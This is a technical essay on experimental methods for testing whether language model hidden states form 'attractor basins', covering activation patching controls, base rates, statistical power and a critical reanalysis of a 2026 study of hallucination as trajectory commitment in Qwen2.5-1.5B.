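Jaca and colleagues also pushed a token's starting vector very slightly and measured the distance between the disturbed and original states through the network. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle, and fell in the last ones. Because this is an absolute distance, growing norms can now mislead in the opposite direction. If the states become ten times longer while the disturbance becomes five times larger, the return ratio is 5, although the disturbance has halved relative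 to the state. Experimenters should report both the absolute and relative figures.

In the level middle part, doubling the push doubled the distance almost exactly. This is consistent with the studies of plateaus, because any smooth function responds in proportion to a sufficiently small push, and a plateau would become visible only with pushes close in size to the distance between natural states.

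In the token-time experiment, the prompt's vectors were disturbed, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs both continued with greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. At some point one token differed, and the distance increased sharply. The phase before that token corresponds to the test with fixed tokens, and the phase after it corresponds to the test with free tokens. The same disturbance can therefore fade in the hidden states and still change the text later.

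The disturbance in this experiment never ended, because the altered prompt stayed in the cache. When Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens, the runs stayed identical to the end at some intermediate window sizes. Identical tokens had filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before the texts could diverge. With large windows, the altered prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged. The divergence therefore depended on repeated access to the altered prompt, rather than on the system amplifying a single disturbance by itself.

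The exact size of the disturbance is also uncertain, because rounding may have changed it. The main experiments used sizes of 0.00035 and 0.0004, and the paper gives a floor of about 0.0005 for rounding noise in the activations. These figures may not be directly comparable, since the sizes are lengths of whole vectors, while the floor is the spacing between individual values. The experiment compared hidden states and sentence meanings but did not label final answers, so two runs that diverged in wording may still have reached the same conclusion.

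### From depth to token time

A return across layers does not imply a return across tokens. Suppose a model's layers completely removed every disturbance to the hidden state before the next token. Its hidden states would then depend only on the text, as they do in undisturbed generation. If someone forced the token "Yangon", the layers would process it as part of the text, and the correction would not draw the text back to "Naypyidaw". Such a model could still be one that only adds up evidence.

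If later layers corrected a disturbance perfectly, it could last only through the text, by changing the next token. A disturbance can also grow through the layers yet have no lasting effect, if both runs keep producing the same tokens and later positions attend little to the altered cache. A test for answer basins must therefore track the disturbance directly across generated tokens.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used components from a sparse autoencoder to steer models toward a topic unrelated to the user's question, then looked for answers in which the model interrupted itself and returned to the question. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families did it in less than 1%. The steering stayed on throughout, including while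 the models returned to the question.

McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 components that are active during off-topic text. Switching these off reduced self-correction by 25%, which links part of the recovery to identifiable processes inside the model. If this reduction applies to the 3.8% self-correction rate, the rate falls to about 2.9%, and most of the recovery remains unexplained.

This is a return in token time, but it is rare, and a single outcome set by the prompt could explain it. The user's question stays in the context, so the model can attend to it again after drifting away, much as deleted ideas return in reasoning text when the prompt still suggests them. A test for two basins would need a prompt with two equally acceptable topics. Experimenters would steer runs on each topic toward the other for perhaps 20 tokens, stop steering, and check whether each run returns to its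 original topic after weak steering and stays on the new one after strong steering.

Repeated paraphrasing avoids one of the main difficulties of token time, the growing state. If each round gives the model only its previous paraphrase, the new text replaces the old one, so the text can return exactly to an earlier version. Jaca and colleagues cite Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who reported that such loops settle into periodic cycles and lose linguistic diversity. In the simplest cycle, the model turns sentence A into sentence B and B back into A.

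A cycle may be an attractor, but a model that copied its input would also repeat itself forever, and it would preserve any change made to the text. An experimenter can distinguish the two by replacing a few words once the cycle has settled and counting how many words differ from the undisturbed loop after each round. The loop has returned if three changed words become one and then none, but if the changes remain, the repetition has no restoring force. Even a clear return would establish an attractor only for the paraphrasing loop, where each step is a complete rewrite. It would not show whether a single answer has an attractor while the model is writing it.

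## Baselines, controls and sample sizes

Token swaps, patches and pushes all yield a flip rate, the share of intervened runs that end in the other outcome. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of runs would have ended there anyway.

### A base rate for each direction

Suppose a model names Yangon as the capital of Myanmar in 70% of its runs and Naypyidaw, the correct answer, in 30%. An experimenter restarts the Naypyidaw runs from the prompt, with a patch intended to push the first new token toward Yangon. Because of a bug, the patch does nothing. The model answers the prompt again, so 70% of the restarted runs end with Yangon, and the patch appears to have corrupted 70% of the correct runs. If the experimenter restarts the Yangon runs in the same way, the patch appears to have corrected 30% of them.

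Each direction needs its own base rate. If the experimenter measures only how often unpatched runs end with Naypyidaw, the 70% corruption rate looks more than twice the 30% "baseline", even though no intervention took place.

The base rate also depends on how much of the recipient's text the program keeps. In this invented example, 5% of runs that begin with either city later switch to the other.

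| Text kept from the recipient | Correct runs that go wrong without a patch | Wrong runs that come right without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 70% | 30% |
| The prompt and the first word | 5% | 5% |

The unpatched runs must start from the same prefixes as the patched ones, use the same sampling rule and cover the same prompts in the same proportions. They should also be new runs, not the ones the experimenter used to select the prompts. A prompt that leads to a correct answer 5% of the time has a 26% chance of producing at least two correct answers in 20 runs. Prompts selected for such a result will, on average, have a lower true rate than the rate observed in the selection runs.

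Unequal base rates can make a symmetrical effect look lopsided. Suppose that a working patch multiplies the odds of the donor's outcome by four in both directions. The rate of Yangon then rises from 70% to 90%, and the rate of Naypyidaw from 30% to 63%. Breaking a correct answer looks easier if we compare the flip rates, but repairing a wrong one looks easier if we compare the increases of 20 and 33 percentage points. The two effects are equal in log-odds.

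### Six controls

A flip rate above the base rate shows that the patch had an effect, but not which property of the donor state caused it. The following controls narrow down the cause, and each has to be run in both directions.

| Control | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Patch in the run's own state | A software error, such as a change to the cache or the random numbers |
| Use a donor with the same outcome | Disruption by any state that does not match the text |
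| Use a donor from another prompt | A general signal, such as caution or a tendency to reason in steps |
| Add a random vector of equal norm | An effect of the size of the disturbance alone |
| Use a donor that has just written the same token but ends differently | An effect of the word stored in the donor state |
| Edit the token and leave the hidden state alone | An effect that a visible change of word would produce equally well |

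The first control should reproduce the unpatched text exactly if both runs use the same random numbers. The random-vector control should match the length of the change that the patch makes, rather than the length of the donor state. If the donor and recipient states both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the patch moves the recipient's state by only about 4.5. Replacing that state with a random vector of length 10 moves it by about 14, so a fair control instead adds a random vector of length 4.5. Mehrafarin and colleagues matched the length of the donor state, so their random vectors may have changed the recipient's state more than the patches did.

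A patch along a learned set of directions needs a stricter control. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares such patches with patches along random directions perpendicular to the learned ones, scaled to produce a change of the same length. It also learns the directions from prompt pairs not used in the test, so that overfitting does not inflate the result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism in question. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis found that a dead salmon "responded" to photographs of people. A network with random weights is a common control, but a weak one here because it doesn't produce sensible answers. The two-topic model from the section on lock-in is a stricter control. It only adds up evidence, so an analysis that finds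 basins in it can't be used as evidence for basins in a transformer.

### Why breaking can be easier than repairing

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the two directions of patching test different things. Noising patches a corrupted state into a clean run and tests whether the original state was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches a clean state into a corrupted run and tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore it. If an answer requires both component A and component B, damaging either breaks it, but restoring one does nothing while the other remains damaged. A wrong state may therefore break correct runs more often than a correct state repairs wrong ones, even if wrong answers do not have the deeper basin.

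Suppose a correct answer requires four intact components. In wrong runs, at least one is damaged, and every combination of damaged components is equally likely. A patch copies a fixed set of components from the donor to the recipient.

| Components in the patch | Correct runs it breaks | Wrong runs it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 93% | 47% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

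In this model, patching one component is eight times as likely to break a correct answer as to repair a wrong one, even though nothing draws a state back. If the components were the hidden states at four successive tokens, the last column would also look like evidence that only a sustained intervention can free a run from its basin. An experimenter can distinguish a basin from a requirement that all four components be intact by following the run after a partial repair. If all four must be intact, the repaired component stays repaired while the answer remains wrong. In a basin, the later states move back toward those of unpatched wrong runs.

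When either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), restoring one (denoising) repairs the answer, but damaging one (noising) has no effect. The reverse is true when both components are needed (an AND gate). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover all the components of an OR gate and that denoising cannot recover all those of an AND gate. Finding both kinds of structure therefore requires both methods.

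Self-repair can hide the effect of damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A correct run can therefore resist damage because the model has redundant components, even if there is no attractor.

It is also easier to make a correct answer wrong than to make a wrong answer correct, because there are many more wrong answers. If a patch only disrupts the model so that it outputs one of 20 cities at random, 95% of correct runs become wrong and only 5% of wrong runs become correct. A random vector of equal norm would have a similar effect, so this control is especially important when testing whether a patch makes correct runs wrong.

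### The right answer by the wrong route

A patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when a patch replaces only the part of a state that lies along one direction.

Take a state with two coordinates. The first is $-1$ in the recipient and $1$ in the donor, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, which is $0$ in both runs. The patch copies the donor's value along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

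$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_r + \big(v \cdot h_d - v \cdot h_r\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now $1$, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Copying the donor's whole state would have given $(1, 0)$ and changed nothing. An experimenter who finds a strong effect along one direction should therefore also patch the full state. If the full patch has no effect, patching along the one direction may have activated a dormant pathway.

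Makelov and colleagues proposed another check, which removes the part of the direction that later computation ignores and tests whether the effect survives. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that this check can reject a genuine direction. In a small network that copies its input, they patched the one unit that carries the signal, changing the output from 1 to 5. With the ignored part removed, the same patch gave only 1.8. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patches in the feed-forward layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases. A failed check is a reason for further tests, but does not prove that the effect is an illusion.

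Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, later examined how often patched states diverge from those the model produces itself, and found such divergence with three common methods. They called a divergence harmless if it does not affect later computation and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, and stressed that the harm depends on the claim being tested.

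Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a researcher could detect the pernicious cases. They added artificial pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all unpatched test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", using the distance between a patched state and its nearest natural neighbours to identify these patches gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46. This was worse than chance because the misleading patches tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

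Liu and Chen's alternative repeats the patched run while keeping each later feed-forward neuron within its range from natural runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. It also tests only a single answer token, so a study of longer text would need to extend it.

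The risk that a patch succeeds through abnormal activity is greatest when an optimiser searches for a direction that works. In the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes of one such search depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity of individual neurons. A complete hidden state from another run is safer than a learned direction because the model produced that state, although not together with the recipient's cache.

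### Outcome labels

An automatic labelling rule should look for the final stated answer, because a search for a single word can mislabel a text that later corrects itself. Texts that give neither answer need a third class, "other", which can be very large. Akarlar labelled texts by matching substrings, and for each of the six prompts about US presidents, at least 17 of the 20 completions fell into this class.

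The measured effect of a patch can depend on how "other" runs are counted. Suppose that after a patch, 100 wrong runs become 30 correct, 40 wrong and 30 "other". The flip rate is 30% if all runs are included, 43% if "other" runs are excluded, and 60% if every run that is no longer wrong counts as a flip. Reporting all three classes, for the base rate as well, helps readers distinguish a patch that repairs the text from one that merely disrupts it.

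Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can improve the logit difference between the correct and the wrong answer simply by damaging the model. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, Yangon, a probability of 90% and the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 2%. If a patch reduces both to 1%, the log-odds of Naypyidaw against Yangon rise from $-3.8$ to 0, although Naypyidaw has become less likely. The experimenter should therefore report the probability of each answer separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found more generally that patching results can change with the metric and with how the experimenter corrupts the input.

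Graders should see the texts in random order, without knowing which came from patched runs. This prevents their expectations from favouring one condition, but ordinary errors still distort the flip rate. If a grader mislabels 10% of flipped texts and 10% of unflipped texts, a patch that never works has an apparent flip rate of 10%. True rates of 33% and 10% would appear as 36% and 18%. Another grader can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample.

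### Few prompts and many layers

Repeated trials on one prompt are not independent, because a patch that works once on a prompt often works again. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two trials on the same prompt and $m$ the number of trials per prompt. The effective number of independent trials is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With eight prompts, three trials on each and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between trials on the same prompt, the 24 trials are equivalent to 12 independent trials. Running 30 trials per prompt gives 240 trials, but these are equivalent to only about 15 independent ones. Adding prompts helps much more. Trials that reuse the same donor run are also correlated.

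A simple analysis is to calculate one effect per prompt, the flip rate minus that prompt's base rate, and treat the prompts as the sample. With eight prompts, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.008$ if all eight effects are positive and $p = 0.07$ if seven are.

Searching many layers makes false positives more likely. Suppose the true flip rate at each of 28 layers equals the base rate of 10%, and the experimenter runs 24 independent trials per layer. The highest observed flip rate will be at least 25% in 54% of such experiments. If the tests are independent, testing every layer at the 5% level gives at least one false positive 76% of the time.

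The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. Another option is to test all 28 layers and either divide the 5% threshold by 28 or use a permutation test. A permutation test randomly swaps the labels "real donor" and "control donor" within prompts, repeats the entire search after each shuffle and records the best result. The best result from the real data must then exceed the best results from the shuffled data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with only 20 random repetitions, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

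### How many trials

Suppose an experimenter expects a flip rate of $p_1 = 0.33$ and a base rate of $p_2 = 0.10$. The experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With $\bar p = 0.215$ as the average of the two rates, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.14 + 0.47)^2}{0.23^2} \approx 49.$$

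With 24 trials per arm, the power is only about 49%. Common complications raise the requirement.

| Situation | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, one planned test | 49 |
| The same, with Fisher's exact test | about 58 |
| 10% of labels wrong | 91 |
| Three trials per prompt, $\rho = 0.5$ | 98 |
| 28 layers, with the threshold divided by 28 | 99 |

Each row changes only one condition, but the complications can occur together. The figure for repeated trials assumes that the two arms use different prompts. Using the same prompts in both is better, because differences in base rate between prompts then cancel out. For a follow-up, Akarlar recommends at least 100 trials per condition and choosing the layers in advance.

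Comparing breaking with repairing requires a patched and an unpatched arm for each direction, four in total. Each arm needs roughly twice as many trials to detect a difference between the two effects as large as the 23 points above.

A test for attractors must also show that small disturbances do not flip the outcome, and a few trials without a flip are weak evidence of that. If none of 24 independent runs flips, the true rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a flip.

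### A checklist in the order of an experiment

1. Decide which of the four claims about attractors the experiment will test, and write down what result would count against it.
2. Define the outcomes, including "other", and fix the text length, sampling rule and statistical test.
3. Sample many prompts, keep those that lead to both outcomes, and set aside some of them for exploration.
4. Measure the base rate in each direction with new runs from the exact prefixes that the patched runs will use.
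5. Check the program. A patch of the run's own state must change nothing, and a full replacement of the cache and newest token must reproduce the donor's behaviour.
6. Choose the layer, position and size of the intervention on the exploration prompts, then fix them.
7. Calculate the number of trials, allowing for repeated prompts, labelling errors and multiple tests.
8. Run the intervention and all the controls in both directions on the remaining prompts.
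9. End the intervention at a fixed token, let the model continue, and measure whether the hidden states return as well as how the text ends.
10. Shuffle the texts from all conditions and have them graded blind.
11. Compare each flip rate with the base rate for its direction, prompt by prompt, and report the uncertainty across prompts.
12. Apply the same analysis to a model that only adds up evidence, and check that it finds no attractor there.

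## A worked check of the 2026 trajectory-commitment study

Akarlar's *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* makes the strongest of the four claims about attractors. It proposes that correct and hallucinated text form two basins in Qwen2.5-1.5B, that a run enters one of them at its first token, and that the hallucination basin is much harder to leave. Akarlar published the results for every prompt and every layer, so readers can recalculate most of the evidence.

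### The experiments and Akarlar's interpretation

Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts at temperature 0.7 and used a word-matching rule to label each completion as correct, hallucinated or other. This design holds the wording of the question constant, and Akarlar calls it same-prompt bifurcation. A prompt counts as bifurcating if it has at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions.

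| Category | Prompts | Bifurcating prompts | Hallucinated completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| False premises | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| Invented people, places and theories | 22 | 8 | 89% |
| Leading statements | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Multi-step questions | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 9% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which marks 27 prompts as bifurcating. The category counts in the main text add up to 28, apparently because they include 13 false-premise prompts instead of 12. The extra one may be a prompt about the Great Wall of China, which had eight correct completions but only one hallucinated. The total also depends on the threshold, since 33 prompts had at least one correct and one hallucinated completion. On the Myanmar prompt, the model answered Naypyidaw three times and Yangon 17 times.

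Akarlar ran the patching experiments on eight prompts, with three trials each, for 24 trials per condition. Each patch replaced the hidden state at step 1, the position of the first generated token, with the state from a run of the same prompt that had the opposite outcome (correct or hallucinated). Akarlar repeated this at each of the model's 28 layers. Patching a hallucinated state into a correct run, which Akarlar calls corruption, made the run hallucinate in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Patching a correct state into a hallucinated run, called correction, made the run correct in at most 33.3%, at layer 24. Akarlar compares both rates with a baseline of 10.4% and a rate of 12.5% for random patches.

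Akarlar also patched layer 20 for up to four steps in a row. Correction rose from 12.5% with one step to 33.3% with four, and corruption rose from 58.3% to 75.0%. Akarlar interprets this to mean that a single patched step is enough to move a run into the hallucination basin, but moving it out requires sustained patching.

The paper discloses many of its limits. It tests one small model, the 95% confidence interval for the 33.3% figure runs from 17.9% to 53.3%, and the analysis doesn't correct for the search through 28 layers. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory, but the abstract and conclusion less cautiously present the experiments as causal evidence for a stable hallucination basin.

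### Does the first token commit the run?

Akarlar's evidence for early commitment is that the KL divergence between the two kinds of run is 0 at step 0 and above 1 at step 1. The divergence must be 0 at step 0 because the two runs are identical until the program draws the first token.

The jump at step 1 is almost as predictable, because different words lead to different next words. Suppose that the token after "Naypyidaw" is a full stop 80% of the time and a comma 10% of the time, while after "Yangon" these figures are 15% and 75%. If the remaining 10% is the same in both cases, the divergence is

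$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.15} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.75} = 1.14.$$

The two runs differ only in punctuation here, yet the divergence exceeds 1. A model that used only the last word could produce the same jump. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first fork, not its mechanism.

Testing whether the first token commits the run requires comparing the outcome distributions after different first tokens. For the Myanmar prompt, the result would be close to trivial, because the first word is the answer. But one of the paper's examples begins "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and the correct and hallucinated completions both continue with "it", so they cannot have diverged at the first token. The correct completion reads "it is called the Amazon River", and the model rejects the premise only in the next sentence.

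Research on other models also suggests that many errors begin after the first token. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models short factual questions. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a correct answer. This total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In about 80% of these cases, the model's first token fit the correct answer but the text that followed did not, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

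Such late divergences make up about 21% of all wrong answers across the nine models. They show that a first token like "Adam" does not always determine the outcome, though many of the remaining errors may begin at the first token. Yeom and colleagues used greedy decoding and did not test Akarlar's prompts, so their results are not a replication.

They also collected 500 longer responses by requiring Qwen3.5-9B to answer in a complete sentence. The probability of a token that could begin the correct answer was close to zero except at the step where the answer started. There it averaged 0.92 in correct responses and 0.77 in hallucinated ones. The start of the answer is therefore probably the position that matters. Prompts such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" put that position at the first generated token.

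### The same outcomes in both directions

The patches test early commitment more directly. At step 1, the donor and the recipient differ only in the one token each has drawn, so patching the lowest layers at that position is close to swapping the token. If the first token committed the run, a layer 0 patch should flip most runs in both directions. In Akarlar's data, it gave 66.7% corruption but only 25.0% correction.

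The layer 0 figures are close to the averages over all 28 layers, 68.0% and 15.9%. (The main text gives 68.5% and 16.0%, but the difference does not affect the argument.) Layer 27, the last layer, also fits the pattern, with 79.2% and 12.5%, although a patch there can change little besides which token is sampled next.

Akarlar's layer table also lists the share of runs that gave neither answer. If the three labels cover every run, we can calculate the full outcome distribution for each direction. Each of the first two rows below pools 672 trials across all 28 layers.

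| Runs | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, patched with a hallucinated state | 15.5% | 68.0% | 16.5% |
| Hallucinated run, patched with a correct state | 15.9% | 67.3% | 16.8% |
| All 27 bifurcating prompts, no patch | 32.4% | 55.0% | 12.6% |

The patched runs had almost the same outcomes whichever state they received. The claimed asymmetry comes from comparing the rate of hallucinated answers in one direction (68.0%) with the rate of correct answers in the other (15.9%). But hallucinated answers were more than four times as common as correct ones in both directions.

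At layer 16, for example, 87.5% of the runs that received a *correct* state ended in a hallucination, equal to the highest corruption rate in the study. At layer 13, runs that received a hallucinated state gave five correct answers, and runs that received a correct state gave one. The correct state led to more correct answers than the hallucinated one at 12 layers, fewer at 10 and the same number at 6. If the trials are independent, the average difference of 0.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points.

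A simple explanation is that the program resampled the first token after the patch and the patch had little effect. Both rows would then show how the eight prompts normally turn out. The program may instead have kept the first token, but the token had little effect on the outcome, which would contradict early commitment.

The effects of the donor's state and the recipient's own text could also have cancelled out. This is harder to believe, because they would have to cancel both at layer 0, where the patch replaces almost everything that differs, and at layer 27, where it replaces very little.

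A reader can narrow this down by checking in the released code whether the program keeps the first token when it generates the patched continuation, and whether the patch stays in the cache or disappears after one draw.

Akarlar's baseline counts correct answers, so it does not resolve the question. It could serve as a comparison for correction, but corruption should be compared with the share of unpatched runs that hallucinate. Across the 27 bifurcating prompts, 297 of 540 completions (55%) were hallucinated, but the paper does not report this share for the eight patched prompts. If 10.4% of their unpatched runs were correct, up to 89.6% could have been hallucinated, and at that upper limit even the highest corruption rate would not exceed the base rate. If the 12.5% for random patches is also a share of correct answers, up to 87.5% of answers after a random patch could have been hallucinated.

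The baseline is also surprisingly low. Only 10.4% of baseline runs were correct, about a third of the 32% for completions of the 27 prompts. Even the eight bifurcating prompts with the fewest correct answers had 16%. Chance could explain the gap between 10.4% and 16%, but not easily the gap between 10.4% and 32%. So either the eight prompts used in the baseline were unusually prone to hallucination, or the baseline runs started from a different point or followed different rules. In either case, the 55% is only a rough guide to the missing base rate.

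### The best of 28 layers

Akarlar takes the peaks at layers 20 and 24 as a sign of where the model is most sensitive. We can compare the differences between layers with what chance would produce if all layers had the same true rate $p$. With 24 independent trials, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{24}}.$$

Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points for $p = 0.68$ and 7.5 for $p = 0.159$. The rates in the appendix vary slightly less than this, with standard deviations of 8.7 and 6.8 points (the main text gives 9.1 and 6.5). A chi-squared test for differences between the layers gives a $p$-value of about 0.7 in both directions.

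Chance also accounts for the peaks. The highest of 28 such measurements is typically about two standard deviations above the average, which gives 87% for corruption and 31% for correction. Akarlar found 87.5% and 33.3%. If the true corruption rate is 68%, a single layer has a 2.7% chance of showing corruption in at least 21 of 24 trials, and at least one of 28 layers will do so in about 54% of experiments. The chance that at least one layer shows correction in 8 or more of 24 trials is also about 54%.

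The trials are probably not fully independent, because every layer used the same eight prompts. If some prompts cause hallucinations much more often than others, the rates should vary less from layer to layer than the formula predicts. If the prompts' true corruption rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected spread between layers would fall from 9.5 to 8.6 points, almost exactly what Akarlar measured. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would fall to 7.3, which would allow for modest differences between layers. The individual trial results would show which figure is right. Either way, the data give no good reason to single out layers 20 and 24.

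The paper's $p$-value of 0.025 has the same problem. It matches Fisher's exact test for 8 correct answers in 24 trials against 5 in 48, so it apparently compares the best correction result with the baseline. Because the search covered 28 layers, the threshold should be about 0.0018. The average correction rate of 15.9% exceeds the baseline by 5.5 points, but the baseline's standard error alone is 4.4 points, since it had only 48 trials.

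Another experiment on the same model produced a very different pattern. *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, a self-published preprint, reports swaps of hidden states at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swaps below a threshold at 62% to 71% of the network's depth had a negligible effect, while swaps at or above it flipped the output immediately. Swapping in a run's own state or a random vector of equal norm did not reproduce the transition.

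In a model with 28 layers, the threshold would lie at about layers 17 to 20. Akarlar's rates barely change there. Corruption averages 68% in layers 0 to 16 and 69% in layers 20 to 27, and correction averages 16% and 18%. Although the preprint measures the immediate output and Akarlar labels whole completions, if a late patch can flip the next token, one would expect the donor state to have some effect on Akarlar's completions, at least in the later layers.

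### Repeated measurements and longer patches

Akarlar measured some conditions more than once, which gives a direct estimate of the noise. Different parts of the paper report success rates of 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% for correction at layer 20 and step 1. With 24 trials each, these are 5, 7 and 3 successes, and the differences between them are well within the range expected from chance.

Corruption in the same condition, at layer 20, was 87.5% in the search through the layers and 58.3% in the experiment with longer patches. We would expect a lower second figure because layer 20 had the highest corruption of the 28 layers in the search, but 58.3% is even below the average for all layers.

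The variation between identical conditions is nearly as large as the effect of patching for longer. The three single-step correction rates span 17 percentage points, and correction rose by 21 points when Akarlar extended the patch from one step to four. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.17$ for the increase from 3 to 8 successes. Pooling the three single-step measurements gives 15 of 72 against 8 of 24, with $p$ at about 0.3. Akarlar reports that correction rose steadily with the length of the patch, which is slightly stronger evidence than the endpoints alone.

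Longer patches also increased corruption, by 17 points, so we can't conclude from the data that only correction benefits from persistence. If both increases are real, they would be unsurprising with or without a basin, because each additional step replaces more of the recipient's state with the donor's.

Akarlar also describes a preliminary experiment that comes closer to observing a return. A direction in the hidden states identified hallucinated runs with about 80% accuracy. When Akarlar removed this direction during generation, the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps and still hallucinated. But the model could have recomputed the signal from the prompt and the earlier text, like the version of the two-topic model that recounts at every step.

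The paper gives no outcome rates for this experiment and reports no matching test on correct runs. If there are two basins, a signal of correctness should also return after being removed from a correct run. Without that test, a single outcome set by the prompt explains the result just as well.

### What the prompt predicts

The paper's last piece of evidence is a linear probe that Akarlar trained to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the hidden state at its last token, before the model had written anything. At layer 15, the predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.776. None of 1,000 random reassignments of the rates produced a correlation as high. Akarlar concludes that the prompt selects one of a few regimes, and that these determine which basins are available.

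Akarlar's own check shows that the probe mostly detects the type of prompt. Among prompts about invented things, the correlation was −0.05, and among those with false premises it was −0.20. Among factual prompts it was 0.45, which was not statistically significant with 14 prompts ($p = 0.066$).

The categories alone predict the hallucination rate better than the probe does. If we predict each prompt's rate from the average rate of the other prompts in its category, the predictions correlate with the observed rates at 0.84. The categories explain 75% of the variance in these rates, while the five clusters that Akarlar found in the hidden states explain 55%. A model that recognises an unfamiliar name, or a question about arithmetic, could produce the probe's result without any basins.

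One cluster contains 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts, including all 12 that the appendix marks as bifurcating. Akarlar calls it the saddle cluster, after the kind of unstable point that can lie on the boundary between two basins. Its average hallucination rate is 46%. A rate near one half shows that the prompts produce both outcomes, which is how Akarlar defined bifurcation. It does not show that the prompts lie near a basin boundary, because a process without basins, such as tossing a loaded coin, can produce the same rate.

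### A redesigned experiment

The easiest useful step is to run the existing program with each recipient's own state as the donor, which should change nothing. If correct runs still end in a hallucination about 68% of the time, the corruption rate is just the rate at which the program produces hallucinations. If nearly all of them stay correct, the original patches had an effect, and a larger experiment is worthwhile.

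The larger experiment needs an outcome that the first word does not determine. The prompt could ask the model to write two sentences about the capital of Myanmar and then name the city on a final line. The name on that line is the outcome. A run that starts by describing Yangon can still end with Naypyidaw, and the experimenter can measure how often this happens.

All prompts should have two specific competing answers, because "correct" means something different for an invented treaty than for a capital city. Each answer should also appear in at least 20% of the completions. Only two of Akarlar's 14 factual prompts, those about Kazakhstan and Ivory Coast, meet this condition. At that rate, it would take about 700 candidates to find 100 suitable prompts. Generating 20 short completions for each candidate would take a manageable amount of compute with a model of this size.

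The experiment then has five steps.

1. **Measure commitment.** Cut each run off just after it first names one of the two cities. Sample ten new continuations from every prefix without a patch. The results show how strongly the first name determines the final answer, and they provide the base rate for each direction.
2. **Add the same words to both runs.** Append a neutral phrase of about ten tokens, such as "The following facts about this city are well known." Measure the base rates again with the phrase in place. The donor and the recipient now have the same text at these positions, and their hidden states differ there only because of what came before.
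3. **Patch the phrase.** Replace the recipient's hidden states at one, four or all ten positions, keep the altered cache, and let the model continue. The city that the recipient has already named stays in its text throughout. A separate condition changes the name and leaves the hidden states of the phrase as they were.
4. **Test for a return.** In other runs, push the states at the phrase only part of the way towards those of the opposite outcome. Then append the same neutral passage to the disturbed runs and their undisturbed twins, and track the distance between them token by token.
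5. **Fix the layers in advance.** Use 30 additional prompts to choose two layers and the sizes of the pushes. Run the final test on the 100 prompts, with all controls in both directions.

With ten continuations per condition, flip rates around 30% and true effects that vary between prompts by 20 percentage points, the average effect in one direction would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7/10 + 0.2^2}{100}} = 0.029.$$

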